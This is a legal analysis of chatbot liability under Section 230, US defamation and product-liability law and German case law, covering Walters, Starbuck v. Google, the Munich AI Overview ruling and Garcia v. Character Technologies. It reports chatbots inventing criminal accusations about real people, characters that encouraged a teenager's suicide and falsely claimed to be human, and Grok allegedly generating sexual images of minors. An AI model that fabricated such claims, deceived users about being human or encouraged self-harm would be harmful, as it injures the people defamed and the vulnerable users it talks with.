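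This passage is the most relevant to chatbots because the advertiser's message works much like a prompt. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says the decision can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new a model produces, as opposed to material it repeats word for word. That reading may go further than the facts require. The investors alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements that deceived them, so the judge did not have to decide whether Section 230 would apply if AI had only rewritten a scammer's lie in better English.

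Seeborg ruled on the same day in the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The claimants were financial professionals who complained that Meta had helped scammers spread advertisements that used their names and faces to fake endorsements of Chinese penny stocks. They argued that Meta became a co-developer of the advertisements by promoting them to likely victims. Seeborg held that Meta had only facilitated the scam, because the scammers alone had chosen to use the claimants' likenesses and lie about their endorsements, and Meta's targeting tools were content-neutral.

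The two lawsuits concerned very similar advertisements but differed in what the claimants said the software had done. A person suing over a chatbot would therefore do better to allege that the model wrote the harmful words than that the company promoted the chatbot or encouraged people to use it. Other courts may draw the line elsewhere. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover an algorithm that recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that if recommendation systems lack protection, other generative AI features may lack it too. Indeed, a company is more closely connected to a sentence its model composed than to a stranger's video its software selected.

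*Ryan* is the least relevant case to chatbots because nobody in it was suing over words an AI had written. Jeremy Ryan, an artist who sells digital works, sued X after it suspended his accounts. Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024) reports that he argued the Section 230 defence should not apply when X uses generative AI to regulate content. The judge disagreed. Removing a user's account is a decision about whether to publish someone else's material, and using AI to make that decision doesn't turn the material into X's own.

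All of these rulings came early in their cases. As Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out, Seeborg accepted the *Bouck* investors' allegations as true and made no findings of fact. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the decision does not bind other courts and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

On 11 June, before the case reached that point, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 law that prevents investors from bringing many securities fraud class actions under state law. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to create false statements, which made it hard to deny that their case was about false statements that led them to buy shares. In July another judge dismissed two similar lawsuits for the same reason. Securities law won't affect a bereaved family suing a chatbot company, but a similar difficulty can arise, because a claimant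 who proves that the company wrote the words must then overcome whatever defences a writer has.

### No ruling yet on a chatbot

No US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own replies. In August 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring still called the law's application to recent generative AI products that evaluate, transform or summarise content an "issue of first impression", meaning that courts had no precedent to follow.

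Companies sued over chatbot outputs have not always asked for a ruling on Section 230. Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide* notes that Character.AI's motion to dismiss relied on free speech and did not explicitly cite Section 230. OpenAI defeated a defamation suit in Georgia in 2025 without a decision on the statute. A company confident of an early win under Section 230 would normally have raised it, although choosing a different defence does not concede that this one would fail.

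Several pending cases could answer this question. Seeborg, the judge in *Bouck*, is also hearing a lawsuit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI failed to warn of its risks. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April Seeborg declined to pause the case while a related one continued in state court, a ruling that did not concern Section 230.

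Three teenagers from Tennessee are suing xAI over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs. Miller (2026) suggests their case may test Section 230 (*US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). Women who appeared in other Grok deepfakes have brought a proposed class action, which a judge has refused to pause or transfer to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

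These claims differ from the Soelberg case because a user gave Grok specific instructions and often a photograph. xAI considers such users responsible. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July over child sexual abuse material he had allegedly made with Grok, while it was also defending lawsuits that blame the company. The man may well be responsible, but the words "in whole or in part" mean that his responsibility does not rule out xAI's. A photograph of a clothed child is lawful until somebody alters it, and in these cases Grok allegedly altered it.

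### Characters that users write

The provider of a character library has a better claim to Section 230 protection than most chatbot companies, because another user wrote part of what people read, namely the character's name, description and greeting. If a creator writes a greeting that calls a named teacher a thief, the provider can use the defence against the teacher's libel claim just as a social network could. Under *Suddeth*, it could probably still use the defence after recommending the character to thousands of visitors, though the Third Circuit might disagree.

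Suppose the creator's hidden instructions tell the character to accuse the teacher of theft, and the character repeats the accusation to a visitor. The provider could argue that its model contributed only grammar, because the creator supplied what makes the reply defamatory. But if the model invents a damaging detail, such as that the teacher took $4,000 from a school trip, that language belongs to the provider under the reasoning in *Bouck*, even though the creator inspired it.

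The same approach can apply to the visitor who wants to hurt themselves. If the creator wrote a friendly greeting and the model later encouraged self-harm, the provider cannot plausibly attribute that encouragement to the creator. If the creator scripted a cruel character that tells visitors to harm themselves, the provider's position is stronger, but it still has to explain the model's part in adapting the script to what the visitor said. In *Roommates.com*, the site lost its defence over answers that its users had selected, because it had built a system that required those answers. A provider is in a better position than that site was if it merely allows cruel characters, but not if it invites creators to make "toxic" characters or offers a tool that drafts them.

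Few creators script a whole conversation, so Section 230 probably protects the provider of a typical character for little beyond the opening message. A court would also have to assess each claim separately, so a lawsuit over a missing age check could proceed regardless of who wrote the character.

### A defence to liability, not an immunity from suit

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided when companies can appeal a ruling that Section 230 does not protect them. Thousands of claimants, including states, school districts and individuals, had alleged that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use and do too little to protect children. The trial judge rejected part of Meta's Section 230 defence, and Meta appealed immediately.

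A party in a federal lawsuit normally cannot appeal until the final judgment. A narrow exception covers certain rulings that would be pointless to review later, such as a refusal to recognise an immunity from suit. That immunity is a right not to go through a trial at all, and winning an appeal after the trial cannot restore it. A defence to liability only protects a company from being held liable, so the company can still get the full benefit of the defence by winning an appeal after the trial.

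Meta relied on the statute's provision that no "cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The judges thought this provision only determined which state laws Section 230 overrides. They noted that Congress creates immunities from suit explicitly, as it has in other statutes. They concluded that Section 230 is a defence to liability and dismissed the appeal. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

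Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticised the decision on behalf of the EFF, a digital rights group. She pointed out that the August ruling does not discuss a passage in *Roommates.com*, where a larger panel of the same court said the statute must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The omission is awkward, but *Roommates.com* did not concern the timing of an appeal, and the August judges explained that the court's loose uses of "immunity" were not binding because the court had never considered that question.

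Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the statute's main benefit was the early dismissal of bad lawsuits. A trial judge can still dismiss a claim at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. But if the judge refuses, the company must now usually hand over documents, question witnesses and perhaps go through a trial before an appeal court considers its Section 230 defence. It can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal sooner, but when Meta asked earlier in the litigation, the judge refused.

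This will affect small services most, since they may settle a weak claim they cannot afford to fight. The timing matters especially for chatbots because whether a model contributed materially to a reply may depend on facts that only the company has, such as the model's training, the instructions it received and the logs of the conversation. If a judge thinks these facts are in dispute, as in *Forrest*, the claimant will get to see the evidence before any appeal. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts were already becoming more reluctant to apply the defence at the first stage.

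The ruling may also delay a precedent on generated text. A provider that loses the argument early must wait to appeal, but a claimant can appeal immediately if a judge dismisses the whole case. The Ninth Circuit might therefore first consider the question in a case that a chatbot company has won.

### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute. In June 2023, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed the defence for any civil claim or criminal charge where the underlying conduct involved the service's "use or provision" of generative AI, but kept the separate protection for good-faith removal of objectionable material. Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, which blocked it.

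Under the bill, courts would not have had to analyse who contributed what to a chatbot's reply. But the word "use" is broad. A social network that used AI to translate a user's libellous post accurately might have lost its defence over the post, although the translation added nothing unlawful. A narrower bill could have removed protection only for what the AI itself contributed, which is roughly the result in *Bouck* under existing law.

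The failed bill to exclude AI from Section 230 protection is weak evidence that the law already covers AI, because courts rarely draw conclusions from bills that fail. Defenders of protection might argue that the bill would have been unnecessary otherwise. However, Fortune describes its aim as clarifying that AI companies would not be immune, which is equally consistent with the view that they never were.

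Hawley later joined the Democratic senator Dick Durbin in proposing the AI LEAD Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue developers. It would address the second element of the defence instead of the third, since a defective product claim does not have to treat the company as a publisher.

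Hawley has also called for the repeal of all of Section 230. Repeal would affect chatbot companies only to the extent that the law protects them now, while every website that hosts users' posts would lose its defence. Congress had made none of these changes by August 2026. The exceptions to the statute that the Ninth Circuit listed that month covered federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and sex trafficking, but not AI.

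## When a reply is the company's own statement

A claimant suing over a chatbot's false statement about them will usually rely on defamation law if they get past Section 230 or sue in a country without it. The court must decide whether the reply is a statement of fact, whether it reached someone other than the claimant, and whether it counts as the provider's own statement. To win damages in the US, the claimant must also prove fault.

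Only a few courts have applied these rules to chatbots. OpenAI won the first American case to reach a decision, but a Delaware judge has since let a similar lawsuit against Google continue. German courts have ordered companies to stop repeating false AI answers, in urgent proceedings that do not require the claimant to prove fault.

### Whether a warning defeats the claim

Mark Walters, a radio host who talks about gun rights, sued OpenAI in 2023 over a reply ChatGPT gave to one journalist. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint from an unrelated lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court gave OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial after both sides had gathered evidence.

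The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and the journalist had the real complaint to compare with the summary. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters failed to show that the journalist believed the accusation.

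The Georgia ruling does not make a general warning enough in every case, because it depended on what this reader knew. A homeowner who asks a chatbot about a builder, for example, has no court document to check the answer against. If a general warning were always enough, any provider could avoid liability for defamation by putting a line of small print under the chat box.

Judge Adams distinguished *Walters* on similar grounds in her Delaware decision of 24 July, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is suing Google over false statements by its chatbots. Google argued that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on them. Adams replied that she did not yet know what the warnings said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the statement,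 so Starbuck could succeed on a point that helped to defeat Walters.

A German court has gone further and rejected a version of Google's argument. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich considered an AI Overview, the generated summary above Google's search results (LG München I, 2026). Google said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. They compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which many people read without turning to the article. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

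Providers will find that last point hard to answer, because they cannot easily promote a tool as a way to save time and then argue that nobody should rely on it. But the judges also observed that the summary itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and they did not have to decide what a prominent warning would have changed. A specific warning, such as that the chatbot could not open the document the user wanted summarised, should count for more than a general one, because the reader then knows which answer to doubt.

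The statement must also be a claim of fact, which a court can test with evidence. A chatbot's statement that someone has a criminal conviction is a factual claim. An obviously fictional scene in a character library may not be one, even if it uses a real person's name. The Munich judges treated the phrase "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false claim of fact, but they banned it because it rested on false claims. They also gave Google's interest in free expression less weight than usual because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's belief.

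### Whether one reader is enough

Lawyers call the second requirement publication. Under the Delaware test that Adams applies, the statement must reach a third party. One person can be enough, so a private chat is not automatically protected. Walters lost for other reasons, not because only one person had read the statement about him. But people who ask a chatbot about themselves and read something false cannot sue for defamation on that basis alone, because the statement has reached nobody else.

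A claimant may find it difficult to prove that anyone else saw the chatbot's reply. A newspaper prints the same article for everybody, whereas a chatbot may accuse someone of a crime in one conversation and not in the next. The claimant often has only their own screenshots, while the provider holds the records of what other people received.

Starbuck is suing Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including false claims that he had sexually assaulted people, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google objected that he had not identified who received them. According to Adams, Starbuck replied that the statements had reached his children and colleagues, and that two strangers had asked him about claims they had received from Google's AI. He also said that, according to the AI's own output, it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

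Google pointed out that Starbuck was calling its AI a habitual liar while asking the court to believe this figure. Adams let the figure stand because a Delaware court asks only whether a claim is possible at this stage, and she could not rule out that the system kept such a count. The figure is still weak evidence, because a chatbot does not normally have access to a tally of other people's conversations, and the number may well be another invention. The two strangers could provide much better evidence if Starbuck can find them, though his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that this might be a problem.

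Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case on this point. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said they had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. According to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, executives found the claim in AI-generated text at the top of the search results and tried and failed to correct it with Google's tools.

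Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court later that year. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* says four of the company's officers joined the lawsuit because some overviews had named them too. The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited reported a lawsuit by the attorney general. If the customers confirm their accounts, Wolf River will have readers who believed the statement and took their business elsewhere. Walters could not show that his one reader had believed the statement about him. No court appears to have decided yet whether Google is liable.

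A claimant may need evidence of harm as well as evidence that someone read the statement. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, required him to identify specific damage to his reputation. Starbuck said he feared that someone who believed the accusations would attack him or his family, and Adams held that emotional distress was enough for the case to continue.

### Whose statement it is

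No American court has squarely decided whether a chatbot's reply is its provider's statement. In Starbuck's case, Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position. Claims Journal (2026) notes that she left the most novel questions for later. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* records that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, in April 2025, over a chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled four months later, so that case did not answer the question either.

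The fullest reasoning on this question comes from a Munich case. A publishing house and its subsidiary complained about the AI Overview that appeared when someone searched for the publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested adding that word. The overview began with "Yes" and linked the business to scams. It claimed, among other things, that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, kept demanding money from people who had paid, and often changed its name to avoid detection. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning about an unrelated business.

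German law distinguishes between someone who directly causes an infringement and someone who only contributes to another person's. A search engine that lists links normally counts as a contributor, so it has to act only after it receives notice of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to its overviews because they summarise other websites.

LG München I disagreed and held Google directly responsible. The overview answered the question in new wording, arranged the material under new headings and included advice on what to do. More importantly, it contained claims found on none of the linked pages. The judges attributed these claims to Google because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. They refused to apply the EU's liability exemption for hosts because Google was doing more than hosting.

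The judges also considered what would happen to the victims if Google were only an intermediary. The publisher could not sue the websites, because they had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false claim that took some research to disprove. This is a good reason to hold the provider responsible for invented claims, but it is weaker when an overview accurately repeats a lie from a website, since the victim can then pursue the website too.

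The judges rejected some of the claimants' requests. They refused to ban a statement that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because the statement was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true and the publisher had not shown it was false. They also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw but the overview did not state.

Some lawyers think the ruling goes too far. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as highly unusual. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, points out that search engines have always used software to select and organise information, and questions whether presenting the result in sentences should make it the provider's own statement. The objection is reasonable for a faithful summary, but the Munich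 overview linked the publisher to companies when the sources had made no such link.

Grünecker prefers the approach of a Berlin court that ruled four days later. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume maker objected to AI answers that listed cheaper imitations of its scents. The court held that Google had not used the maker's trademarks in its own commercial communication, because users would understand the answers as information gathered from other websites. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's note, argues that the two rulings need not conflict. The Berlin answers largely stayed within the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The legal question also differed. A company can make a statement about a perfume without advertising it, so the Berlin ruling offers little guidance on who is responsible for a false accusation.

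Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal against the Munich decision. No ruling on an appeal appears to have followed, but another court has adopted the Munich court's reasoning. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order of 24 September from the regional court in Aachen. A colleague had searched for a doctor's name together with the German word for suspension from duties. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers, confused the doctor with another former professor and generated an answer stating that he had been suspended and convicted of a crime. The court held Google responsible for the answers because it provides the tool that generates them.

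A Hamburg court had reached a similar result for a built-in chatbot in September 2025. Grok's account on X had posted a claim that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as the company's own statement and ordered the company behind Grok to stop repeating the claim. Pfitzer calls the Grok and Aachen decisions comparable, though attribution was arguably easier in Hamburg because the post appeared in public under the chatbot's own name and Grok did not present it as a summary of search results.

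The Munich court's reasoning should extend to a chatbot that answers only from its training, because its provider cannot plausibly say that it was only helping users find other people's pages. However, the judges also relied on Google's ability to compare the overview with its sources. Such a chatbot has no list of sources, so its provider would need another way to check a complaint. In a library of chatbot characters, a court could also hold a user responsible for writing a character that makes the accusation.

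### Fault when nobody read the sentence

An American claimant who wants damages must show that the provider was at fault, even though nobody there chose the words. Private individuals can often succeed by proving negligence, meaning that the provider did not take reasonable care to get the facts right. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the provider knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice does not require ill will.

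A public figure suing a company has to show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication, because a company has no single mind. At a newspaper, these people are usually the reporter and editor. For a chatbot, they might be engineers, safety staff or complaint handlers, none of whom will normally have seen the sentence before a user did.

Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes invented facts. The Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. This seems a correct application of the actual malice standard, since knowing that a system makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular statement is false. But it means that a provider can know its system has a high error rate and still not be at fault, under that standard, for any individual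 error.

Notice can give a company the knowledge it otherwise lacks. Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, after Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck then sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs in his lawsuit.

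Adams held that these complaints could support a finding of actual malice. The letters might have identified the same false statements and reached people who could have stopped them but chose not to. Google argued that Starbuck had not said what was in the letters or explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams thought he did not have to at this stage. She also would not assume that the legal department was the wrong recipient, since managing an AI system is a team effort.

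Starbuck also alleged that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams would not rule out that the AI could accurately report on its own design. She was applying a very low threshold, and the theory will probably look much weaker once there is evidence. Language models readily produce explanations of their own behaviour, including false ones, particularly when a user presses them for an admission. The letters support the claim better, because Google's files should show who read them and what happened next.

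The lawsuit now moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses. Delaware's rules are unusually permissive at the first stage, as Volokh and Bambauer's *Can AI Libel You?* discusses, so the decision is only modest evidence that Starbuck will win.

Eugene Volokh set out two routes to proving fault in a 2023 law review article. Under the first, a provider that learns its model is making a specific false claim about someone should take reasonable steps to block it. If the provider does nothing and the model repeats the claim, that person can argue that the provider knew it was false. Under the second, a private individual could argue that the provider designed the system negligently. Volokh gives the example of invented quotations. Software can check whether quoted words appear in any source, so a provider that omits this check may have been negligent.

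The proposal to block claims after notice is attractive because a provider would not have to predict every error, but it is harder to carry out than removing a post. According to the Berlin judgment, Google's AI writes a new answer to every search, so there is no stored sentence to delete. A filter for the exact wording will miss a paraphrase, while one that blocks a person's name will also suppress accurate information. In the Munich case, a search eight days after the publisher's formal complaint still produced a largely similar text.

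A provider also has to decide whether the complaint is true. Some people will object to accurate reports of their convictions, and a company that fears a lawsuit may remove those reports too. Grünecker warns that broad liability would encourage such excessive caution. It prefers a system in which providers must manage risks and investigate complaints without being treated as the publisher of every answer.

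LG München I thought that Google could have investigated the complaint by comparing the overview with the pages it cited. This would have worked well in that case, because the pages did not support the accusations. According to Pfitzer, the Aachen court said that Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. That test is less convincing, because chatbots often agree with whoever is correcting them and might also "confirm" a false complaint.

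Volokh's negligence route does not require notice, but it does require evidence of what a careful provider would have done. A claimant might show that competitors check accusations of crime against a reliable source, or that the company's own tests had revealed a high error rate for questions about people. Nina Brown, a media law scholar, argued in 2023 that product liability suits chatbots better than defamation law does, because it depends on the design rather than a publisher's state of mind. A defamation claim based on negligent design is close to her position, although the claimant must still identify a false statement and someone who read it.

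The German claimants did not have to prove fault because they sought an injunction, a court order to stop, rather than damages. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaches the Munich order, but the order does not compensate the publisher for lost sales. The order remained necessary even though newer overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google had not given a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that its system would repeat the old claims.

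Notice still mattered in both German cases. The Munich judges considered whether a provider should have to check an answer only after a complaint, but did not need to decide because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form. In Aachen, the doctor had complained twice and Google had refused to act. A provider that investigates complaints promptly would therefore be in a better position in either country, though German courts may require it to check answers before anyone complains.

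### Replies that harm the person who asked

Defamation law protects a person's reputation with others, so it rarely helps someone harmed by their own conversation with a chatbot. A reply that encourages self-harm may tell the user that they are worthless or that their friends would be relieved, but the user is the only one who reads it. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes is also irrelevant, because the danger does not depend on the user believing a false statement.

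The same problem arises with false information that is not about anyone. If a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine, the error can kill the person who asked, but it damages nobody's reputation. People also cannot normally sue for defamation over a false claim about a vaccine, or over a slur against a group so large that readers would not connect it with a particular member.

Defamation law would sometimes give the claim to the wrong person. Suppose a companion chatbot falsely tells a teenager that his mother has stolen from him, and he cuts off contact with her. The mother might have a defamation claim, because the chatbot falsely accused her to someone else. The teenager may have suffered more, but he would have to argue instead that the company designed or ran the chatbot carelessly, or that the chatbot was a defective product.

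## When US courts treat a chatbot as a product

Families suing American chatbot companies over suicides and other injuries have mostly relied on product liability and negligence, neither of which requires a false statement about anyone. But courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a text as a product, and a chatbot's replies are text. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a case go ahead by separating the design of an app from what its characters said. The parties settled before trial, and as of December 2026 no US court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for an injury as the maker of a defective product.

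### What a claimant must prove

Product liability in the US is mostly state law, so the details vary. To win a design defect claim under strict liability, the claimant must show that the company supplied a product, that its design made it unreasonably dangerous, and that the danger caused the injury. Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the design's danger against its benefits, often by considering whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost.

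California, where most of the injury suits against OpenAI are pending, recognises both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-utility test. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on what an ordinary customer would expect. Hardly anyone expects a chatbot that helps with homework to encourage a child's suicide, even though people have few settled expectations about chatbots. The risk-utility test would depend more on engineering evidence, such as whether a version that ended dangerous conversations would have been much less useful to other users.

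In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant argues that the company knew or should have known about a danger, did not warn of it adequately, and could have prevented the injury with a proper warning. The last point is hard to prove after a suicide, because a warning may not change what a person in crisis does. Parents therefore tend to argue that a warning would have changed their own actions.

Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. It does not require a product, so a claimant can still have a case if the court decides that a chatbot is not one. Lawyers plead negligence alongside strict product liability. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by Tech Justice Law, which has brought many of these suits, alleges defective design and failure to warn under both theories. It also alleges "negligent undertaking", which means carelessly performing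 a protective task one has taken on. A company that announces a crisis feature and builds it badly might be liable on that basis even if it had no duty to offer the feature.

### Two objections: services and ideas

Chatbot companies argue that they provide a service rather than a product. Unlike the buyer of a typical product, such as a car or chair, a chatbot user receives no physical object, and the company can change the model overnight. However, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, also treats some intangible items as products if people distribute and use them in much the same way as physical goods.

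Courts have split over whether apps are products. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was one, in a case alleging that it had distracted a driver who then hit someone. The federal judge in the social media addiction litigation considered features individually and allowed product claims over some of them. But in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that social media platforms were not products, though she let negligence claims continue. Her ruling does not bind the California judge handling the OpenAI cases, but OpenAI could reasonably cite it to argue that its chatbot is not a product, and the families could cite it to argue that their negligence claims should continue even if OpenAI wins that point.

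The second objection is that ideas are not products, even when a company sells them in a physical object. In the leading case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Ninth Circuit, 1991), the two mushroom enthusiasts lost their product liability claim over the encyclopedia. The court said that product liability law had developed for tangible things and that applying it to ideas could deter people from sharing them. It also rejected their negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of its books.

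The enthusiasts had cited rulings that treated aeronautical charts as products. The court answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce its intended result might also count as such a tool.

A chatbot resembles the chart when it calculates a dose from a patient's weight and the book when it discusses whether life has meaning. *Winter* also seems less helpful to chatbot companies on negligence than on strict liability, because Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia, while a chatbot's provider configures the system that composes each reply and often trains the model too.

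### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out her allegations. Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Within a couple of months, she says, he was addicted. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and eventually paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. When his parents took his phone away, he found it five days later and asked a character what it would say if he came home to it right then. The character urged him to, and he died soon afterwards.

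Garcia complained about what the characters said, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide, and about how the company had built the app. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them report problems or exclude indecent content. She also alleged that the characters stuttered, showed the typing dots used in messaging apps, and often insisted that they were real people.

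Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its app was a service and its characters' words were ideas. Conway noted that courts had refused to apply product liability to the text of *Dungeons & Dragons* materials and to the ideas in a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But courts distinguish ideas from the thing that delivers them, as the Florida court had done with Lyft's app. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app".

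Conway accepted that the conversations may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning works well for age checks, because if the app had kept 14-year-olds out, Sewell could not have had any of the conversations, whatever the characters said. It is less convincing for human mannerisms, because a stutter reaches the user as words in a reply. Conway treated the mannerisms as design without explaining why they were not expression, so later courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

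Conway's reasoning on duty may matter as much as her product ruling. People do not normally have a legal duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia argued that the company's control over its chatbot was enough, but cited no authority. Conway relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm, and can control it, must take precautions. The complaint alleged that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app, so the negligence claim could continue.

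The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known how dangerous it was. The defendants wanted her to show that she habitually read warnings or monitored his technology, but Conway found no authority requiring that at this stage. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the conduct was directed at Sewell when his mother was not present.

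Google also remained in the case, although it said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Under Florida law, a component supplier can be liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google later supplied computing services the app needed to run. Publishing similar technology for anyone to use would not have been enough. Product liability may therefore extend to companies that supply a chatbot's provider, though one that only sells access to a standard model would have a better defence than Google did.

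Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Nobody had tested the evidence, and Conway repeatedly limited her conclusions to that stage. National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that in July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately.

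The parties settled in January 2026, before trial, so no appeal court has reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it. According to scenarica's newsletter article *the warning label*, the settlement was part of a package covering cases in four states. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending a design-centred approach to AI, but one preliminary ruling is weak support for that claim. Goldman (2025) was more cautious, suggesting in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope.

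### The free speech defence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, can defeat a lawsuit as well as a statute, because damages can silence people as effectively as a ban. Character Technologies argued that it barred every claim in *Garcia*. The argument depends on users' right to receive what the chatbot produces, not on any rights of the chatbot itself, which Conway said has none. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve.

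The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that chatbot output is speech under the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters and dialogue, and a conversation with a fictional queen has both. AEI also describes many cases, cited in the company's motion, in which courts dismissed claims that films, games or other media had led a minor to suicide or homicide.

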